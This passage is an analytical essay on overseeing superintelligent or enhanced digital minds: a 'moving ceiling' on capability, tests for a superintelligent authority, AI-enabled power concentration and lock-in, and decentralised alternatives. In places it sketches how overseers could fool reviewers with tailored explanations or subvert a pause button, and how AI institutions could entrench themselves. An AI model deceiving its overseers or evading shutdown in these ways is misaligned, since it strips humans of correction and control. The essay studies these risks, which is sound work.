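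He had argued in 2013 that enhancing people's memory, reasoning and control of their emotions could protect democracy from a knowledgeable elite if everyone had access to the technology. By 2016 he was more doubtful. Enhancement that took people only to the limits of human ability, or slightly beyond, could narrow the gaps between them but leave them unable to follow an algorithm that weighs billions of pieces of data. More radical enhancement might help, but he considered it highly speculative. If people had to merge with the systems to understand them, he wasn't sure that the idea of an individual moral agent would survive.

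Danaher's most hopeful suggestion combines review with enhancement. The law would permit only systems that the most able people could understand, and enhancement would bring everyone else up to their level. This closely resembles a moving ceiling with an upper limit on the overseers' lead. A society of digital persons would already have the technology for enhancement, but Danaher's other conditions would still apply. Everyone would need access to it and would need to learn how the system worked, since citizens don't automatically know the overseers' rules just because they are more intelligent.

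### Six tests for a superintelligent authority

In his paper, Rost asks whether a superintelligent AI could hold a limited post in government and still meet democratic standards. He imagines an AI that handles one field, such as monitoring threats to humanity's survival, while human institutions control everything else, can override or dissolve the post, and must renew it periodically. He assumes that the AI is at least trying to do its job. He then applies six conditions, each of which he treats as necessary.

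| Condition | What it asks | What a solution would need |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons for its decisions? | New political theory |
| Accountability | Must it explain itself and face consequences? | Technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Technical progress |
| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest its power? | New political theory |
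| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels of government can't? | Better institutions |
| Resilience | Can society cope if it fails? | Better institutions |

Rost calls the failures of accountability and corrigibility "contingent", because better tools for reading and controlling AI might remove them. He calls the other four "structural", because they would remain however the AI was built. Better institutions might still fix the failures of subsidiarity and resilience. For example, several AIs could check one another so that society didn't depend on one, and an independent body could enforce the limits on the post. Legislators who saw the AI do well would be tempted to keep giving it more tasks, which would put those limits under constant pressure.

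He thinks legitimacy is harder, because even if researchers find ways to reveal an AI's hidden reasoning, people may be unable to follow it. A judge's 200-page opinion is hard to read, but a diligent citizen can get through it because she and the judge have the same kind of mind. A superintelligent AI would be valuable because it could think in ways that people can't, so requiring it to reason in human terms would take away much of its advantage.

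The idea of non-domination comes from the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree if someone could interfere in their lives at will, even if that person never does. The usual remedy is to reform the institution that has too much power. Rost argues that this won't work if the power comes from the capability gap itself, because new rules wouldn't narrow the gap.

Rost considers the objection that any superintelligence was bound to fail democratic standards. He replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same six conditions, and that central banks, for example, largely pass the test of accountability. This is a fair reply, but part of the result is still true by definition, because he calls a gap "radical" when the watchers can no longer evaluate the institution well enough for the usual checks to work. A society with a moving ceiling would need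 to know how large a radical gap is, and he gives no figure.

### The moving ceiling's best answer

Unlike Rost's citizens, who stay as they are, citizens under a moving ceiling become more intelligent along with the overseers. If the overseers score 100 and the leading citizens 80, their relationship may be more like the one between central bankers and legislators' economists than the one between a superintelligence and the human public. A limit on the overseers' lead would keep it that way, so many citizens could follow the overseers' reasons and explain them to others.

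Growth also lets citizens judge old decisions later. In the earlier illustration, where the overseers' lead stays between 1.25 and 1.6, each round of upgrades makes both sides 28% more capable. After one round the leading citizens score 102, slightly more than the overseers did when they stopped the chemist's research. Citizens could then reopen her case with as much ability as the overseers had when they decided it. If every decision got such a review, the overseers would know that people as capable as they were when they made it would eventually read their reasons.

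Late review can't give the chemist back her lost years. It also requires a complete record that the overseers can't alter, and it fails if growth stops. But it is an advantage over an arrangement in which only the overseers grow. A fixed cap on both overseers and citizens would make judging easier still, since nobody would ever be far ahead.

### Citizens who stay behind

The answer works only for citizens who grow. Some will refuse enhancement for religious reasons or for fear of becoming someone else, and others won't be able to afford the hardware. Biological people can't grow much. Suppose a citizen starts at 80, level with the leading citizens, and never changes. After ten rounds, the overseers are still ahead of the leading citizens by a factor of only 1.25, but they are ahead of her by a factor of nearly 15, which leaves her in much the same position as if she faced Rost's superintelligence.

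Society could measure the overseers' lead against its least capable adults instead of its most capable. But if one of those adults refused enhancement, and the overseers could never be more than three times as capable as she is, growth would have to stop after three rounds. Her refusal would then impose a fixed cap on everyone else.

Another possibility is to let only enhanced citizens judge the overseers. An argument by the philosopher Jason Brennan, which the economist Bryan Caplan discusses in Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, would support this. Brennan argues that a society may keep incompetent people from voting because they have no right to exercise power over others, not because knowledge gives anyone a right to rule. A society could then tell unenhanced citizens that they weren't competent to vote on the overseers, no matter how well they had understood politics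 before others were enhanced.

Estlund's worry about hidden biases is a strong reply, because one of the biases would be easy to see. Enhanced citizens can grow further only when the overseers do, so they would have a personal interest in approving the overseers' upgrades and overlooking their faults. Citizens who had refused enhancement would have no such interest and might suffer some of the overseers' worst abuses, so taking away their votes would exclude the people with most reason to complain.

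Unenhanced citizens could keep their votes and rely on enhanced representatives to explain the issues. If each person can explain things reliably only to someone with at least 80% of their own capability, bridging a fifteenfold gap in capability takes a chain of about twelve links. If each link had a 5% chance of distorting the explanation, it would arrive intact only about 54% of the time. Citizens would be safer hearing from several independent representatives, because they could at least notice when the representatives disagreed, though they couldn't necessarily tell who was right.

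Unenhanced citizens could also use a power that requires less understanding. The overseers' mandate could expire every few years unless a majority of all citizens and a majority of the unenhanced both voted to renew it. Nobody would have to prove misconduct. But a very persuasive citizen whom the overseers were investigating could turn the unenhanced against them. A delay of several months between the vote and the overseers' departure would give others time to expose the deception, and a rival body could take over when they left. Requiring both majorities would also give the unenhanced a veto, which they could use to hold everyone back. The veto may be justified because it would keep them from being at the mercy of minds they can't understand, but enhanced citizens would probably disagree.

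### When the overseers write the explanation

Even citizens who can follow an explanation need to know whether it gives the real reasons. The overseers will usually write it, and they can choose the version most likely to persuade. Suppose each defence of a bad decision has a 10% chance of convincing a particular reviewer. If the overseers could simulate her reactions accurately and test twenty different defences, they would have an 88% chance of finding one that worked. This assumes that the attempts are independent, which favours the overseers. A more intelligent reviewer would be harder to fool, but the overseers would have the same advantage if they could predict her reactions too.

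The overseers may also have good reasons to keep an explanation secret. A full account of the forty steps from the chemist's research to a weapon would be instructions for building the weapon. Danaher mentions a milder version of this problem, in which governments keep algorithms secret so that people can't game them. The overseers could show such an explanation to a few reviewers, including one chosen by the chemist, but the public would then have to trust the reviewers.

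Citizens could require overseers to record their reasons before anyone knows how a decision will turn out, so that the overseers can't invent better ones afterwards. Citizens could also pay a critic to write the strongest case against each major decision, since weak judges do better when an honest and capable critic shows them what to check.

Citizens could also test whether an explanation helps them predict what the overseers do next. If the overseers say they stop research when it meets certain conditions, people who have studied those conditions should be able to guess most of their decisions in new cases. If people can't, the stated reasons are probably incomplete or false. This test requires much less intelligence than following the overseers' reasoning, so even some unenhanced citizens could take part. But overseers could still pass it if they followed their stated reasons in ordinary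 cases and abandoned them only in a rare, important one.

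## Does this prevent the concentration of power or only move it?

How much power an oversight body would gain depends on what society would otherwise do. The table compares a moving ceiling with a fixed cap and with no limit.

| Regime | Who has the most capable mind | What enforcement needs | Whether society can undo a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | Whoever grows fastest, perhaps a private citizen | Police who can cope with minds of any capability | Hardly, since it would have to restrain minds that had already outgrown it |
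| Fixed cap | Everyone at the cap, including the enforcers if it applies to them | Inspection of all large computers, and force against anyone over the limit | It can raise a cap that is too low, but lowering one means shrinking people's minds |
| Moving ceiling | The overseers, by law | The same inspection and force, plus repeated safe upgrades | Fairly easily until citizens receive their upgrades, and with difficulty afterwards |

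The pursuit version, in which citizens grow freely while the overseers try to keep up, belongs in the first row. Its overseers have no legal right to a lead, so it is less likely to create a new ruler but also less likely to protect anyone.

### A lead guaranteed by law

Under a moving ceiling, the law allows only the overseers to be the most capable minds. If they must be at least 1.25 times as capable as any citizen, no citizen may be more than 80% as capable as they are, and the overseers themselves check whether anyone is. A similar competition law would keep every other firm at least a fifth smaller than the largest one and let the largest inspect everyone's accounts.

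A moving ceiling matters most if the overseers become corrupt. Opponents of a corrupt government can usually find people as able as its officials. Under a moving ceiling, anyone as able as the overseers would already be breaking the law, so the overseers could legally arrest them even if they had done nothing else.

The overseers could take power without staging a coup. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, said in a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi that AI could concentrate power while elections carried on as usual. AI workers could replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse an order, and citizens would lose influence over a government that no longer needed their labour or taxes. In one of Hadshar's examples, people still vote, mostly for whoever offers the best state handouts, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and shape what voters believe.

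Hadshar thinks people might fail to prevent a concentration of power even though almost everyone would lose from it, including many of today's elites. It could happen too fast, or people might not recognise it in time, and those best placed to resist might be growing too rich to bother.

She was talking about AI companies and governments, but a body of digital overseers could also copy its staff instead of relying on other people's labour. If it also owned enough hardware to support itself, a legislature could no longer restrain it by cutting its budget. The body should therefore rent its computing power with money that elected representatives vote on regularly.

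### Would a fixed cap concentrate less power?

Supporters of a moving ceiling can reply that a fixed cap also needs a powerful enforcer. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, consider a doomsday device that is cheap and easy to build once invented. They think stopping it could take new and extreme forms of surveillance, restraint and global cooperation. One actor might have to control the technology, or a monitoring system might have to catch every hostile move in time.

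Superintelligence might discover a weapon, for example, and a cap on intelligence might prevent the discovery. But the cap's enforcers would have a similar problem with minds that exceed the cap. If someone could build one from ordinary computers in a private building, the enforcers would need to know what was running in every such building and be able to shut it down.

The reply is right about surveillance and force, but it leaves out the enforcers' own intelligence. If the cap applies to them too, society knows roughly the limit of what any one of them can do, and judges and critics can be just as capable. Under a moving ceiling, the overseers can do more after each round of enhancement, and society has to check each time whether its safeguards against them still work.

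The advantage of the cap is smaller than it looks, because a limit on each mind doesn't limit how many minds the enforcers run. Suppose a society has enough hardware for a million minds at the cap and the enforcers control 5% of it. They can put 50,000 of the most capable minds in existence to work on one problem, which few groups of citizens could match. The cap would have to cover the enforcers' total computing power as well. Outsiders could check computing power more easily than intelligence, since they would mainly have to count machines.

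A fixed cap, like a moving ceiling, would require somebody else to inspect the enforcers for secret enhancement. A cap that openly exempted them would be the worst arrangement for anyone worried about concentrated power, because the enforcers could increase their intelligence without limit while everyone else remained capped.

### Power without intelligence

Much of this argument assumes that greater intelligence brings greater power. The reading-group page *Superintelligence 8* quotes a review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in which the computer scientist Ernest Davis questions that assumption. Bostrom points out that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans enormous physical power. Davis replies that a much larger increase earlier in evolution had no such effect.

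A better example of power without intelligence is Bostrom's hierarchy of digital police, where a few humans with root access might control many superintelligent minds. He compares the human in charge to a mad king who has a hopeless court and mediocre officials but rules able people.

Root access is powerful because a software mind can think only while a machine runs it. An operator who pauses the machine stops the mind, and it can't respond until he starts it again. Even a more intelligent mind can defend itself only beforehand, for instance by persuading the operator or breaking his controls.

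A dull official who can pause everybody is more dangerous than a brilliant overseer without that power. This weakens the case against the moving ceiling, since being more intelligent doesn't by itself make the overseers rulers. It also weakens the case for a fixed cap. If one office had root access to every citizen's machine, a cap on intelligence would leave that power intact and make the citizens less able to resist it.

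Power may still shift towards the more intelligent. Bostrom notes, for example, that chimpanzees don't rule humans. The operator relies on software he may not understand, and if the overseers wrote that software, his pause button may work only when they want it to.

Society can disperse root access more directly than it can disperse intelligence. Citizens could run their minds on machines belonging to many operators, so that nobody could pause everyone. The law could also make the more damaging powers harder to use. One official might be able to pause a mind for an hour, while deleting or altering it would require seven of nine independent key-holders to agree. Even an hour's pause would need a good reason, because a mind running a thousand times faster than a human would miss about six weeks of its own time.

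On its own, a moving ceiling mostly shifts power from whoever would have grown fastest to whoever controls the overseers. How dangerous that is depends on what else they control and whether anyone can take that power away from them.

### How long could an oversight body keep its power?

An oversight body that became a ruler might be much harder to remove than any human government. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make three claims about a world with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person:

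- People could preserve detailed values and goals far into the future without losing any information.
- With enough investment, they could build AI-run institutions that would very probably pursue those values faithfully until something outside stopped them or the values themselves told them to stop.
- If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and let it defend itself, it could last for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

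These claims are about what is feasible, and the paper says little about how likely anyone is to do it. It begins with what ended past regimes: foreign armies invaded, leaders died and their successors thought differently, new technologies favoured new values, and soldiers changed sides. An institution that governed the whole world would have no foreign enemies, and its AI staff would neither age nor change sides.

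To keep its values from drifting, the institution could store complete minds that hold its founding values and wake a fresh copy to judge each difficult case. It could also give several copies the same facts in different orders and let them vote, so that a random shift in one copy's values would rarely decide the outcome.

It could also afford to watch everybody. The paper estimates that in 2022 it cost $10 an hour to rent about as much computing as a human brain does. At that price, one watcher per citizen, working day and night, would have cost nearly $88,000 a year. If the price fell tenfold every decade, which is near the low end of the historical range in the paper, a watcher would cost under $1,000 a year after twenty years.

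Some of the historical reasons are weaker than others. The paper cites Anders Sandberg's analysis, which found that the average dictator would hold power for only four more years if nobody aged. The larger change is probably that a ruler would no longer need human supporters.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think the arguments about storing values and resisting outsiders are solid. They are less sure that anyone can give AI stable values, and they have no argument that rules out every source of drift. They still think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, unless aliens intervene.

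### Which conditions would the overseers meet?

The paper sets demanding conditions for the institution to resist every opponent. The institution needs uncontested military and economic dominance and an unlimited supply of reliably loyal agents. It also has to try to keep its power for as long as possible.

An enhanced oversight body would probably dominate its own society militarily, since it must be able to stop any citizen. But it needn't own much of the economy, and a neighbouring society might be able to defeat it. It could copy its members, but human minds change over time, and according to the paper, copies of a human mind might come into conflict because each would care about its own happiness.

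The body could end up clinging to power even though nobody would design it to. The paper points out that an institution can become more stable gradually, with no clear moment of lock-in. Overseers who asked for a little more protection from interference after each emergency might, without planning to, become almost impossible to remove.

The moving ceiling would also make it easier for the overseers to stay at the cutting edge of AI, because the law would keep every citizen below them. According to the paper, an institution that watches very capable minds may have to hold that position, possibly by banning anything better.

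In another respect, a fixed cap is more worrying, because if both institutions became tyrannies, the one built on a fixed cap might well last longer. Values are easiest to preserve if technology stands still, since testers never have to judge a mind more capable than their own and fewer new questions arise. The enforcers of a fixed cap would be closer to that situation than overseers who keep changing. Each upgrade of the overseers risks corrupting them, but it also gives outsiders an occasion to examine or replace them.

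Stability can also protect people. The paper describes institutions that resist every source of change except approved ones, such as voting, and says a government might prevent revolutions while still letting people vote for a different system. An oversight body like this would have staff who obeyed election results even when their own leaders told them not to. Society could also save copies of the founding overseers, with their consent, and wake them from time to time to judge whether the current overseers still followed the original mandate.

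### Doing without a central guardian

Some people would rather not create such a body at all. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann argue that civilisation is already a superintelligence, since people, firms and machines together can do far more than any individual. It has no single goal, but it tends to serve people's interests because much of what they do together is voluntary, and people rarely join in unless they expect to benefit. Peterson and colleagues would spread advanced AI among many owners with different aims, so that nobody could dominate.

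They think it is a mistake to ask who should rule. They admire the framers of the American constitution for concentrating on how to avoid tyranny and for setting different interests against one another. The resulting system is slow and inefficient, which they consider worth accepting to avoid something much worse.

In a passage quoted in *Superintelligence 22*, the economist Robin Hanson compares living among far more capable minds to retiring abroad. A retiree needs his neighbours to keep the law and respect his property, but they don't have to share his values. Hanson thinks weaker people could prosper if the powerful kept the peace with them under the same law they used among themselves. That condition might not hold, because powerful minds could agree on one law for each other and a worse one for everybody else.

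For a digital society, the most useful part of the decentralist case is probably secure computing. If a mathematical proof shows that a program never lets one user alter another's memory, the proof holds however intelligent the attacker is. Peterson and colleagues point to seL4, the core of an operating system, which has a security proof and withstood a full-scale mock attack. If citizens' minds ran on such systems, the overseers would need a much smaller lead in computer security.

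But the proof assumes that the hardware matches its design, and a manufacturer could build in a backdoor. Cost is a problem too. Peterson and colleagues say that wide adoption becomes very unlikely if a security mechanism costs even 3% more than an insecure one.

Somebody would still have to look for weapons, and Peterson and colleagues think that top-down surveillance tends to lead to abuse. In *The Transparent Society* (1998), David Brin proposed that people should be able to watch the authorities as closely as the authorities watch them. Peterson and colleagues say this could keep abuses in check but would destroy privacy. They also describe a network of automatic monitors that would reveal nothing to any human until an agreed warning sign appeared. The monitors would watch one another and act at once against any that malfunctioned.

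Brin's idea works best among people of similar intelligence. If a citizen and a far more intelligent overseer can each see everything the other does, the citizen may still not work out what the overseer is planning, while the overseer will understand nearly everything the citizen does.

The automatic network avoids some of that difficulty, but it still concentrates force. Peterson and colleagues say it would create an effective monopoly of force, though every party would share in it. They would publish the design and have everyone switch the network on at the same time. This is safer than trusting one body whose chief might misuse its power. But if every monitor had the same design, an attacker who found a flaw could exploit it everywhere.

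### When attack is easier than defence

Mutual watching is weakest when attack is easier than defence, because neighbours must then catch every attacker before he acts. When defence is easier, they can still contain an attacker they failed to notice.

Suppose that a thousand groups could each destroy civilisation, that each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of trying in any year, and that mutual watching stops 99% of attempts. The risk from attacks is then about 1% a year, or nearly 40% over fifty years. A central body that stopped 99.9% of attempts would cut the fifty-year risk from attacks to about 5%.

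But the central body might become a permanent tyranny. If people considered that as bad as the end of civilisation, the body would be the better choice only if its chance of becoming one stayed below about 0.9% a year. Nobody can estimate either risk that precisely, but supporters of central overseers still have to show that the overseers would prevent more danger than they add.

Peterson and colleagues concede much of the objection. They say that preventing attacks with biological weapons would take about as much monitoring as a pervasive surveillance state conducts, and note that present surveillance can't even stop the illegal drug trade.

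Peterson and colleagues also describe a danger in the period before a shared defence exists. Engineers could design advanced weapons and defences long before anyone could build them, so several parties might be waiting for building to become possible. All of them would gain from switching on the shared defence together, but each might attack first for fear that another would. Peterson and colleagues see no simple answer to this.

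A society could combine the two approaches. Neighbours could watch one another for crimes whose damage they could contain, while overseers more intelligent than the citizens could watch only for the few kinds of attack from which nobody would recover.

### Enhancing only what detection needs

The overseers' lead could then be limited to far fewer areas. They might have the best tools for finding break-ins and hidden weapons research, but only ordinary ability in strategy, persuasion and business. Peterson and colleagues mention a similar proposal by the engineer Eric Drexler, who would apply superintelligent AI to specific problems without building a single agent that is good at everything.

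Skills for detecting crimes can also help people commit them. An overseer who can find any flaw in a program can use it to break in, and one who recognises a new weapon from a list of purchases has a good idea of how to make it. It would be safer to leave the overseer's mind alone and put the skill in a tool that gave only a warning and the evidence for it. But a criminal could divide a plan between finance, software and rumour so that each part looked innocent to the tool examining it. Overseers with narrower abilities will miss more of these plans.

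Hadshar wants more groups to share the lead in AI, instead of narrowing that lead. Like Fisher, she wants the legislature and the courts to have the best AI, but she would also give it to investigative journalists. She favours several competing developers over one central project. She thinks helping people understand what is happening is useful in more situations than measures against one kind of power grab, which might only shift the chance of success from one actor to another.

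A moving ceiling could exempt some judges and journalists, letting them become as intelligent as the overseers without giving them police powers. They could expose abuses that other citizens would miss, but each exemption would create another mind that ordinary citizens couldn't easily check.

### Overseers for a fixed term

A temporary lead might also be safer. A citizen could save a copy of himself, accept the enhancement, serve for five years and then revert to the saved copy. No overseer could then spend decades building personal power.

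He could agree to this beforehand but might no longer agree when the time came. By then he would have five more years of memories, and perhaps new friends and convictions. If he is still the same person, reversion erases his memory of those five years, like severe amnesia. If the enhancement has made him someone else, reversion ends that person's life, and the consent of the man who signed may not count. Forethought says that frequent resets would raise severe ethical problems if applied to human minds, but does not try to settle them.

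Reversion could also make the overseers less safe, because it would give the most capable minds in society a strong reason to rebel as their terms ran out. Shorter terms would give each overseer less to lose, but also less time to learn the work.

It would be gentler to make him, or an overseer who resigned, wait for his next upgrade. In the earlier illustration, one round lifts the ceiling on citizens from 80 to about 102, so a former overseer who stayed at 100 would then be within the law and could keep both his enhancement and his memories. Until then, he could accept close supervision or volunteer for a pause. This works only while the ceiling keeps rising. Under a fixed cap that exempted its enforcers, a retired enforcer would stay above the limit forever.

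### Keeping detection apart from force

Society could also deny the overseers, as its most intelligent body, any means of force. They would look for dangerous plans and report them to a court, and a separate police force, no more capable than other citizens, would act on the court's orders.

William Binney, then a senior official at the US National Security Agency, started a surveillance programme called Thinthread that worked somewhat like this. It filtered the data it collected and automatically encrypted information about individuals. According to Peterson and colleagues, it decrypted someone's data only if a judge found probable cause to connect that person with a serious crime.

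The arrangement depends on a judge who can assess the evidence. If she can't, the overseers can direct the police by choosing what to report. A 99% approval rate could mean either that the overseers' requests are excellent or that the judge has stopped checking them.

An independent office could test the judge by adding invented cases to the ones she reviews, each convincing but with a flaw a careful judge would notice. If she approved half of them, the court would be adding little protection. Even if she rejected them all, she might still miss deceptions by overseers more intelligent than the people who wrote the test.

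Some threats would also move too fast for a court. The overseers could pause a citizen for a short time, with the pause ending automatically unless a judge extended it. To stop them from punishing someone with repeated pauses, the law could limit how often they paused the same citizen and require compensation for anyone they paused without good reason.

Such protections would be hardest to keep in a crisis, when people are most willing to give them up. The agency cancelled Thinthread just before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and eventually replaced it with a similar system that had neither the filtering nor the encryption. An oversight body could be harder to change in this way if the courts held the decryption keys, because the government would then need the courts' cooperation to read the data.
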